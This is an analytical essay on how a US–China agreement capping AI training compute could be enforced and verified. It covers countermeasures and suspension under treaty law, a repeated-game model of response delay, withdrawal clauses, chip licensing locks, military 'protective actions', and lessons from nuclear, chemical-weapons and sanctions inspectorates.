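Suspension under Article 60 changes what a state owes, whereas in a countermeasure the injured state temporarily breaks an obligation that still binds it, to push the violator back into compliance. Lawyers generally consider the right to take countermeasures part of customary law, according to the London think tank Chatham House. The International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts that advises the UN General Assembly, set out its limits in a commentary that governments and courts still use.

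In the invented case, the most important limit on countermeasures is that a violation must actually have occurred. A state that takes countermeasures on its own reading of the facts "does so at its own risk". If the United States took countermeasures and China's operator had in fact trained three lawful models, the United States would be the only country in breach.

Countermeasures must also aim to secure compliance, not to punish, so they must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. It may not use force, violate fundamental human rights, mistreat diplomats or ignore a dispute procedure the two countries have agreed on. The response must be proportionate to the injury, and the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* notes that a state that exceeds this limit can itself incur responsibility.

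A state's response can be proportionate without being identical to the violation. In 1978 France refused to let an American airline change to a smaller aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast to Paris. The United States ordered Air France to stop its flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted this measure, although it appeared harsher than the French one. According to the International Law Commission, the injured state need not suspend the same obligation the violator broke, though suspending a closely related one is more likely to count as proportionate.

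That freedom would be useful under a compute cap. The most obvious reply to an oversized Chinese model is an oversized American one, but that is hard to reverse because either model could be copied. Withholding chips or money is easier to undo. China would not escape a countermeasure by pointing out that the run had ended on day 8.8. Countermeasures can continue until the violator repairs the damage, and the United States could argue that this means deleting the model.

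Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, so a government can use it without a prior violation by the other state. The commission's examples include embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. American controls on chip exports are also retorsion unless trade law forbids them, which China argued at the World Trade Organization that it does. If an AI agreement promised China a supply of chips, however, stopping the supply would be a breach that needed a legal excuse. American negotiators would therefore probably prefer to keep each year's licences discretionary.

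### How slow can a response be?

The threat of losing the agreement can keep both countries honest, but only if they expect to lose it soon enough. A simple repeated game shows how soon. Two countries decide in every period whether to comply. Suppose that:

- c is what a country gains per period while both comply;
- d is what it gains per period while it cheats undetected;
- p is what it gains per period after the other side has responded, for instance by ending the agreement;
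- δ, the discount factor, is the present value of one unit of gain a period from now, and lies between 0 and 1;
- L is the number of periods a cheater enjoys before the response.

Cheating is tempting and the response hurts, so d is larger than c, and c is larger than p. A country that always complies gets c now, δc from the next period, δ²c from the one after, and so on. The sum is

c ÷ (1 − δ).

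A country that starts cheating gets d for L periods and p for ever after, which is worth

[d(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L] ÷ (1 − δ).

Compliance pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives c ≥ d − δ^L(d − p), and rearranging gives

δ^L ≥ (d − c) ÷ (d − p).

The top of the fraction is the extra gain from cheating, and the bottom is how much worse off the cheater becomes when the other side responds. A longer delay makes the left side smaller, and a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile.

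For illustration only, let c = 3, d = 5, p = 1 and δ = 0.9. The fraction is then 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 about 0.48, a response after six periods still deters cheating, but one after seven does not.

A cheater that keeps its forbidden model after the agreement ends may have a lasting lead. If that raises p to 2.5, the fraction becomes 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8, and the longest tolerable delay falls to two periods (0.9^2 = 0.81). If p rises above about 2.8, even a response after one period fails to deter cheating. A reliable way to get the model deleted would lower p, so it would help deter cheating as well as repair the damage.

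If false alarms occur in 5 per cent of periods and each one ends the agreement, the agreement lasts 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 periods on average, even if nobody cheats. It has less than an even chance of surviving the first 14. False alarms also weaken the deterrent to cheating, because a country that expects the agreement to collapse anyway has less to lose. The same steps as before give the same rule with 0.95δ in place of δ, so a δ of 0.9 becomes 0.855.

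| Gain after the response (p) | Longest delay, no false alarms | Longest delay, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 periods | 4 periods |
| 2.5 | 2 periods | 1 period |

The length of a period is a choice. If it is three months, the 454 days the IAEA's Board took to report Iran come to about five periods, which would be fast enough in only one of the table's four cases.

How soon anyone notices cheating depends on verification technology that is not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judged that the vast majority of the methods it reviewed would need years of research before they could be used. It described the difficulty of telling from power consumption alone what chips are doing, and warned that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one large run. It also suggested that physical inspections could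 often replace missing technology, so the delay in the early years would depend largely on how much access the two governments allowed.

The model assumes that both countries know all the payoffs and that these never change, although a year of AI progress could change every one of them. It leaves out third countries that might catch up and the possibility of an advantage large enough to end the game. It also assumes that the injured side responds. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, recall that the other powers knew of Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War but lacked the will to act. In the model's terms, detection was quick but L had no limit.

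People also disagree about how large d is. Scher and colleagues think the incentive to cheat is illusory because everyone loses a race to superintelligence, including the winner. If they are right, d is smaller than c and a state never gains by cheating. But this affects a government's decisions only if the government believes it, and neither the US nor China has so far acted in a way that suggests it does.

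### Suspending in steps

The response in the model is permanent, which is needlessly harsh when the delay is short. Suppose instead that the accuser suspends the agreement for T periods and both countries then go back to complying. Cheating fails to pay if the loss during the suspension is at least as large as the earlier gain:

(c − p) × δ^L × (1 − δ^T) ≥ (d − c) × (1 − δ^L).

With the first set of numbers (c = 3, d = 5, p = 1, δ = 0.9), the shortest suspension that deters cheating is as follows.

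| Periods before the response | Shortest suspension |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 periods |
| 2 | 3 periods |
| 3 | 5 periods |
| 4 | 8 periods |
| 5 | 12 periods |
| 6 | 21 periods |

Fast detection therefore allows mild penalties, and an agreement with mild penalties can survive a false alarm. A three-period suspension is a nuisance if the accusation turns out to be wrong, but a 21-period suspension would be almost the same as leaving the agreement.

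Article 60 permits a state to suspend a treaty in part, so the United States could respond to the Chinese data centre in stages. When the meters showed nine days of unexplained use, it could hold back new chip licences and ask for the training records. If China did not produce them within two weeks, the United States could also stop renewing existing licences. It would suspend the cap only after an inspectors' report or a refusal to admit inspectors, and even then it might allow American companies only one larger run. In the Texas version, China could start by slowing rare earth exports.

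Inspections and data sharing should be suspended last. They are easy to suspend, as Russia did under New START, but the side that suspends them loses information about the other when it most wants it. A state that suspends a treaty must do nothing that would prevent the treaty from resuming. A larger American model would come close to breaking that rule, unless the government kept it locked away until the dispute ended.

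### Leaving the agreement

Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw, after giving notice, if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention generally allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and requires at least twelve months' notice.

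| Agreement | Notice | Countries that have given notice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate (no reason needed) | 1 year | United States, 2019 and 2025 |

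North Korea's case shows that a notice period can do little to restrain a state that wants to leave a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and many parties still do not recognise its withdrawal.

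#### Four months or twelve

Lennart Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement. He imagines that a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members would want to be free of the limit before the outsider caught up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could keep them bound by the limit for too long. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that an earlier study examined.

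The argument depends on where the cap is set. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run, and he bases his building times on facilities of that size, which use up to a gigawatt of power. The hypothetical cap of 10^24 FLOP is far lower. The 10,000 chips in the example reach it in under three days and need roughly 14 megawatts, which many existing data centres could supply. An outsider would therefore not need to build anything, and any notice period long enough to be useful would be too long to keep the members ahead. Finke's method would suit a much higher cap, or a country with almost no data centres.

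Members could try to rely on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention instead of a withdrawal clause. The article sometimes excuses a state after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's rise might qualify. But it covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had discussed the danger could hardly claim they had not foreseen it. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and did not allow members to leave early in peacetime. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, the treaty lapsed two years later, and the naval race resumed.

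Finke also proposes that the whole agreement end after five years unless the parties extend it or agree on conditions for relaxing it. A known end date weakens the threat in the repeated game, because a government that cheats shortly before the end has no agreement left to lose. If a response took five three-month periods, the threat would not deter cheating in the last fifteen months.

The two MIRI drafts, one by Scher and colleagues and the other the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make leaving much harder. Both require twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They want a barrier to leaving because a country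 that left in order to race might prompt others to follow.

The clause would force a government that left because of an outside threat to give up the chips it needed to meet that threat. A government that wanted to race would have no reason to obey, and could keep its chips and accept the consequences. The clause would therefore mostly bind a country that had lost interest in AI. It might also keep the United States and China from signing, since either would lose its whole AI industry if it ever needed to leave. Finke argues that an agreement that preserves too little sovereignty makes violations more likely.

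A country that has caught the other cheating can suspend the treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention and plead urgency, which is faster than withdrawing. The drafts do not say whether it would then have to surrender its chips, and it would certainly argue that it did not.

### Chips that need permission to run

Export controls are the remedy the United States already uses. They require no treaty, finding or vote, but they can be evaded. Dodge and Hochberg, who favour much stricter controls, describe a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of public tenders that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use such chips through cloud services, which would not require importing them. Controls also take effect slowly, because a country denied new chips keeps those it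 has, and AI chips typically stay useful for a few years.

Hardware could make the response much faster. Scher and colleagues describe three arrangements, none of which they put in their own withdrawal clause:

- American and Chinese officials install kill switches in each other's large clusters, so that either country can permanently shut off the other's.
- New AI chips come with locks that need regular approval from several countries, and stop working if one withholds it.
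- Both countries move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate it if one of them left.

The lock has a large legal and practical advantage over the kill switch. A refused licence can be granted again the next day, so refusing one is a reversible countermeasure, while a permanent shutdown looks like punishment. The executive council would control the draft's own remote shutdown, so using it would seem to need the accused country's consent. The lock avoids this problem because the chips stop unless both countries renew the expiring licences, so the accuser can stop them by doing nothing.

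Shorter licences can limit how far a run exceeds the cap. The invented data centre performs about 3.4×10^23 FLOP a day. If its licences lasted a week and one began with the run, the operator could reach 2.4×10^24 FLOP, well over twice the cap, before anyone could refuse a renewal. With daily licences, refusing renewal as soon as the run passed the cap would stop it at no more than about 1.3×10^24 FLOP. In the repeated game, L would shrink from months to a day if someone noticed what the chips were doing.

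Such chips are not available yet. Scher and Thiergart thought one design, a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, could take less than two years to develop and test and could then be added to existing chips. The lock would have to withstand a government with the chip in its own laboratory, which is harder than keeping out ordinary thieves. It would also have to be on Chinese chips, or China could switch from Nvidia's chips to its own.

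Neither government is likely to welcome its rival's power to switch off its chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chips it sold in China. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued publicly against building in kill switches. American generals would object just as strongly to Chinese control over computers they might need in a war over Taiwan. A country about to attack would have a strong reason to switch off the other's chips first, and a shutdown caused by a false alarm would harm hospitals and banks that used the same data centres. Negotiators could exempt military computers and allow a minimum level of use during disputes, but an operator could hide a forbidden run in an exempt centre.

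### Protective actions

Both MIRI drafts allow more than the law of countermeasures does. If there is credible evidence that a country is working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to, any party may take "protective actions", including cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips, and military strikes on data centres. Under the drafts, force is a last resort, to be used only after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, unless there is too little time for these. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and must limit harm to civilians. Other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression, and the executive council reviews it afterwards.

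The treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence. A training run of 3×10^24 FLOP would therefore count as an attempt to build superintelligence, even though several models already in public use took more computation to train. The United States could then claim a right to bomb a Chinese data centre over meter readings that three smaller, lawful runs could also have produced, and China could claim the same right against a data centre in Texas.

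The clause's legality is doubtful. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and it allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The drafts rely on a right to act before any attack. Lawyers dispute whether two countries can use a treaty to consent in advance to strikes on each other. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states may not set aside even by agreement, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among these norms. The drafts also allow strikes on countries that never joined. A treaty cannot create obligations for those countries without their consent, so the promise not to retaliate would not bind them.

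Scher and colleagues defend writing this down. They argue that governments would do what they thought necessary for their security anyway, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence and may prevent abuse. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's centrifuges, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the American bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. The strikes on Iran also left inspectors unable to account for its enriched uranium, which weakens the case for force as a means of verification.

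Force against China or the United States would also have to be quick. The run passes the cap on day 2.9 and ends on day 8.8, so a government would have less than six days to detect it, judge the evidence and attack. A later strike would destroy the chips but perhaps not the model, which the operator could have copied elsewhere.

#### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal does not depend on a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that any country bidding for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks on training, and eventually strike data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt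 and Wang think the situation already resembles this, and they want to make it more stable by giving clear warnings about which actions would bring which responses and by building large data centres away from cities.

Covert sabotage has some appeal as a remedy because it could spoil the forbidden model, reducing what the cheater gains, and the cheater could put up with it quietly. But it deters only if the cheater knows why its training failed, and the attacker has good reasons to keep that secret. An operator might also mistake an ordinary chip failure for sabotage.

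The nuclear comparison is weakest on what triggers a response, because a dangerous training run, unlike a missile launch, is hard to identify. It looks much like a permitted run, so the attacker has to guess what the finished model will be able to do. The state under attack has to guess whether a cyberattack on a data centre is the whole response or the start of a war. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States left open a nuclear response to major non-nuclear attacks on its infrastructure. It might well regard a Chinese strike on a large data centre in Texas as such an attack, and a treaty clause asking it not to treat the strike as a provocation would do little to restrain it.

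### Would reciprocity be enough?

The hopeful view is that two countries can sustain an agreement through reciprocal suspension alone, in which each stops complying when the other stops. In tournaments that the American political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, computer programs played a repeated game much like the one above. A program called Tit for Tat, which cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move, won twice. It never cheated first, retaliated as soon as its opponent cheated, and resumed cooperating as soon as its opponent did.

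In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, applies similar reasoning to the two governments. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and thinks it enough to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". She would also have the two countries agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and on which development steps to slow or pause when the signs appear. She thinks a permanent limit on speed would be harder to negotiate.

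Axelrod's programs always knew what the opponent had just done. When players sometimes misread a move, two Tit for Tat programs can punish each other for many rounds over one mistake, and more forgiving strategies do better. The United States and China would often misread each other if they could monitor compliance only with power meters. Wagman's warning signs would be even harder to judge than compliance with a compute cap, because most of the evidence is held within companies' research teams.

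Even if everyone reads the evidence correctly, reciprocity has a particular weakness in an AI agreement. A country can answer a broken trade promise by raising tariffs, which bring in some revenue, but the matching response to a broken compute cap is to train larger models, which is the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues fear that one withdrawal would set off others. If a government shared their view of superintelligence, it would be threatening to do something it believed might kill its own citizens, and its rival might doubt the threat. The threat would be more convincing from a government that saw AI mainly as a source of power, but that government would also be more tempted to cheat.

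Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, reject an AI treaty altogether. They expect that American courts and companies would obey it while the Chinese Communist Party made sure that Chinese ones did not. They call meaningful verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They want the United States to deny its adversaries chips, software and talent for as long as it and its allies control the supply, which they estimate will be five to ten years.

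Dodge and Hochberg's strongest historical evidence is that the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran a huge weapons programme in violation of it, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. In the repeated game, that is an L of seventeen years. But the convention had no inspectors, and the remark about the legal brief concerns what people do with a finished model. A training cap limits something more physical, the work of thousands of chips over several days. If nobody can track those chips, the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer will fail too, as their own examples of smuggling suggest. It is also unsafe to assume that the United States always carries out its treaty obligations, since Texas executed José Medellín in defiance of the ICJ.

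Chinese officials have their own reasons for doubt. In July 2020, Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry and later China's ambassador to the UN, responded to American demands that China join nuclear talks with Russia by saying that China would be happy to take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. In July 2024, the ministry put off nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing has also seen the United States leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal and, in 2019, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

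Fu's objection also applies to AI. A cap on new training runs would be the same for both countries, but each would keep the models and chips it already had, and the United States has more of both. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for something in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips. The more the United States granted, the more it could later withhold if it caught China cheating, and China would know this when it signed.

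## What inspectors can achieve without enforcement

Suspension and withdrawal deter cheating only if the injured government learns of violations quickly and is seldom wrong about them. An inspectorate can help with both, even if it cannot punish anyone and the United States and China are free to ignore its findings. It can take measurements that both governments trust, have people who work for neither government interpret the evidence, and publish a record that other countries can act on.

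Shared measurements mainly save time. If both governments receive the same meter readings on the same day, they don't have to argue about whether the readings are genuine, and talks can begin with the accused government's explanation. Shared data also prevent false alarms from guesswork, such as estimating a building's power use from satellite images.

A neutral technical judgement mainly reduces false alarms, but it takes time. Suppose that American intelligence wrongly suspects a violation in 5 per cent of periods, the rate used in the repeated game, and that inspectors using different evidence are wrong equally often. If Washington acts only when both agree, the rate of false alarms falls to

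0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or one in 400 periods instead of one in 20. The United States would also miss more real violations. If each source catches 90 per cent of them, the two together confirm only 81 per cent. The calculation assumes that the two make their mistakes independently, and if both misread the same power meter, the second opinion is worthless.

A public record helps other countries respond faster. With it, a government that has no spy satellites can decide whether to stop selling chips to the violator without relying on Washington's or Beijing's account of what happened.

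### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and both countries have signed it but not ratified it. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty. DiNanno said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock waves.

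American officials released their evidence in stages. On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the event's time as 9:18 GMT and its magnitude as 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Six days later he presented what he called newly declassified details, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). A monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded the signal, and comparison with past explosions and earthquakes pointed to an explosion. The signal also looked like a single blast, whereas mines usually fire their charges in a rapid series.

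China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume, although his energy secretary later said this would not include nuclear explosions.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, was best placed to judge the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* quotes its head, Robert Floyd, as saying on the day of the accusation that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the time of the alleged test. Eleven days later, he added in a CTBTO statement (2026) that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. The coordinates he gave are about 59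 kilometres apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the data could not establish their cause.

Decoupling could account for the small signal. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which estimated that a cavity in rock reduces an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne explosion would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes. A standard formula for hard rock relates the magnitude m to the yield Y, in thousands of tonnes of TNT:

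m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y.

A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 5 tonnes. If the explosion was decoupled, its yield would be 20 to 40 times larger, roughly 110 to 220 tonnes, which fits the American account. But an ordinary 5-tonne blast or a small earthquake would have the same magnitude. The formula was designed for much larger explosions, so these yields are only rough estimates.

Outside experts could not settle the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found that the balance of different seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak, only one good station had recorded it, and earthquakes can produce similar patterns. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS found no sign of a test in satellite images, but a decoupled test might leave none.

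Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of the network's recordings for signals resembling those of earlier events in the region. His program automatically found 30 events, which no analyst had yet reviewed. The official bulletin had listed one, which he considered too strong to be mistaken for a secret test. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that most came from mining and other industry. A more sensitive search thus also finds many more harmless explosions, each of which could cause a false alarm.

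An inspection might have helped, but the treaty's provisions for on-site inspections and clarification apply only once it is in force. That requires ratification by 44 named countries, nine of which have yet to ratify, including the United States and China. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve an inspection, so an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. An inspection in 2026 would also have come very late, since xenon-133, one of the radioactive gases that escape from underground tests, loses half its activity about every five days.

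The CTBTO's data at least let other governments test the American claim. They ruled out a large explosion unless it was decoupled, and they gave seismologists a time and place to check. Floyd's first statement was less helpful, because people could easily take it to mean that no test had occurred. An inspectorate that reports finding nothing should say in the same sentence how much it could have missed.

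Better sensors near the test site would have narrowed the disagreement. Yeaw said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to its Lop Nur site as the United States allows to its Nevada site. By September 2026 the two governments were discussing China's nuclear arsenal in private, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, as described in The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

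A week later CNN reported that China had raised the idea of visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Americans were also willing to discuss visits to test sites, according to Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), but China still refused any talks that might limit its arsenal. Feshchuk (2026) reported in *Эксперт оценил планы США и Китая по взаимным визитам на ядерные объекты* that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, denied that the two countries were discussing visits.

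In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The United States had suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding an agreed limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests, but its estimates depended on how well the rock under the Soviet site carried seismic waves. The treaty containing the limit, signed in 1974, took effect in 1990 with new verification rules.

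### Tear gas in Ukraine and Russia's lost seat

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had more evidence to examine in Ukraine, because Ukrainian investigators could give it physical samples. It reported on them in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025, and each time its laboratories found CS, a tear gas that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use against rioters but bans in war.

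OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), the last of the three, concerns a drone that Ukrainian border guards shot down near the village of Mariivka on 28 February 2025. Ukrainian investigators collected two grenades, remnants of the drone, and soil and plants from the site. OPCW staff did not collect the samples, so they had to check how the Ukrainians had done it. They compared videos and documents with the dates stored in the digital files, interviewed six people without Ukrainian officials in the room, and confirmed that the chain of custody was intact. Two laboratories then tested the samples independently and found that both grenades had contained CS.

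The OPCW did not say who had used the gas, and when it issued its first report it stressed that it had not tried to identify the source, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that it also did not name the user after laboratories confirmed CS in three incidents. But the published details point strongly to Russia. One guard had intercepted the drone's video and recognised the power lines between his post and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which is across the river in Russian-held territory. Ukraine told the OPCW's executive council that Russian factories make grenades of that type, and cited the three reports and a joint statement by 59 countries in its case against Russia.

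The inspectors thus turned evidence from one side of a war into evidence that other governments could use, without issuing a verdict. They were not especially fast, as the first report came 59 days after the incident it covered and the third 112 days after. The reports also covered less than the accusations, since Britain and the United States say that Russia has used chloropicrin, a more dangerous chemical, as well as tear gas. Russia also accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals and expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027, according to Fenin (2026), in *Следствие везли*.

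In November 2023 Russia lost the seat it had held on the OPCW's executive council since the organisation began. It received 65 votes, one short of the minimum, according to TASS's *Russia’s absence from OPCW Executive Council weakens Convention*. *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, attributes the result to Russia's attack on Ukraine and its violations of the convention. Russia lost again in each of the next three years, with 51 votes in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*, and 46 in 2026, according to UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026).

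The tear gas findings cannot have caused Russia to lose the seat, because the first came a year after the vote. They may have helped keep Russia out since then, but so may the war itself. Konstantin Kosachev, a senior Russian senator, said in 2023 that his country's absence significantly weakened the convention. According to Sputnik's *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026), Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained after the 2026 vote that countries with shared military and political interests, presumably NATO members, would hold more than a third of the seats. If he counted correctly, the complaint has some substance, because any 14 of the 41 members can block a decision.

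An AI agreement could not copy this penalty. The OPCW can work without Russia on its executive council, but an AI agreement's council would lose one of the two countries it was created to restrain if it excluded China or the United States.

### The North Korea panel and its replacement

From 2009 a panel of eight experts monitored UN sanctions on North Korea for the Security Council. It reported twice a year on smuggling, weapons and stolen cryptocurrency. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel closed at the end of April.

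Russia's ambassador argued that the panel had come to rely on biased Western information and poor evidence. Russia also wanted the Council to review the sanctions every year. Western governments thought Moscow was protecting its own purchases of North Korean weapons, which the panel had begun to investigate. In the panel's last weeks, three of its experts examined missile debris in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv and concluded that it came from a North Korean ballistic missile. They said they could not independently determine who fired it or from where.

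In October 2024 eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN, where no Security Council veto can close the team. The countries were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands.

Its first report, in May 2025, covered trade between North Korea and Russia. The team found that in 2024 North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition, at least 100 ballistic missiles and more than 11,000 soldiers. Russia had supplied air-defence equipment and over a million barrels of refined oil, at least twice what the sanctions allow in a year. In October 2025 the team reported that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since January 2024.

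North Korea's foreign minister called the team unlawful, and Russia does not recognise its authority. The more serious criticism is that all eleven members are allies or close partners of the United States. The old panel included Russian and Chinese experts, which made its agreed findings harder for their governments to dismiss. Those governments could also influence its work, and in 2018 Washington accused Russia of pressing the panel to change a report that implicated Russians. The new team avoids such pressure from within, but it has no member who could persuade sceptics that it has considered innocent explanations.

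If China or the United States vetoed the renewal of an AI panel, as Russia did with the North Korea panel, the panel's supporters could set up a similar group. But China could then form its own group to investigate sites in Texas. Each group would publish what its members already believed, and neutral governments would still not know which to believe. An inspectorate written into the AI agreement would be much more useful, particularly if its funding and mandate did not depend on a periodic vote.

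### What inspectors could measure in a data centre

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six sources of evidence about large AI projects: security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually use these to verify compliance, but they expect that cheats could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done. They study the use of thousands of chips for several months, whereas the training run in the invented case lasts only nine days, which leaves inspectors much less to examine.

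| Fact in dispute | Evidence both countries could share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Inspectors' counts and security cameras | Misses undeclared sites |
| How hard the chips worked | Power meters | Readings can look the same for one model or three |
| What the chips computed | Logs and saved copies of the model | The operator may withhold or forge them |
| Whether several sites shared a run | Network taps | Suitable taps still need development |
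| Whether a secret data centre exists | Little, apart from chip sales records | Depends mostly on national intelligence |
| Whether anyone kept a copy of the model | Little, apart from interviews | People can lie |

The most useful evidence in the invented case would be the saved copies of the models. Operators usually save a model at intervals during training so that a fault does not destroy their work. These copies could show whether the Chinese centre started from an untrained model three times, to train three models, or trained one model, which by the fourth day would already have had three days of training.

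Inspectors could check this by repeating small parts of the work, a method Scher and Thiergart also describe. The inspectors would load a saved copy of the model into a separate cluster that both governments trust, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Repeating one-thousandth of a lawful run takes 10^21 FLOP. A cluster of 100 H100s working at 40 per cent of its maximum performs 3.96×10^16 FLOP per second, so the check would take about 7 hours, or about 21 hours for the start of all three declared runs.

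The operator might have forged other parts of the record. Suppose inspectors divide the three runs into 3,000 parts of 10^21 FLOP, and 5 per cent of those parts are false. If the inspectors repeat 60 parts chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one false part is about

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent.

With 500 chips, that would take three and a half days.

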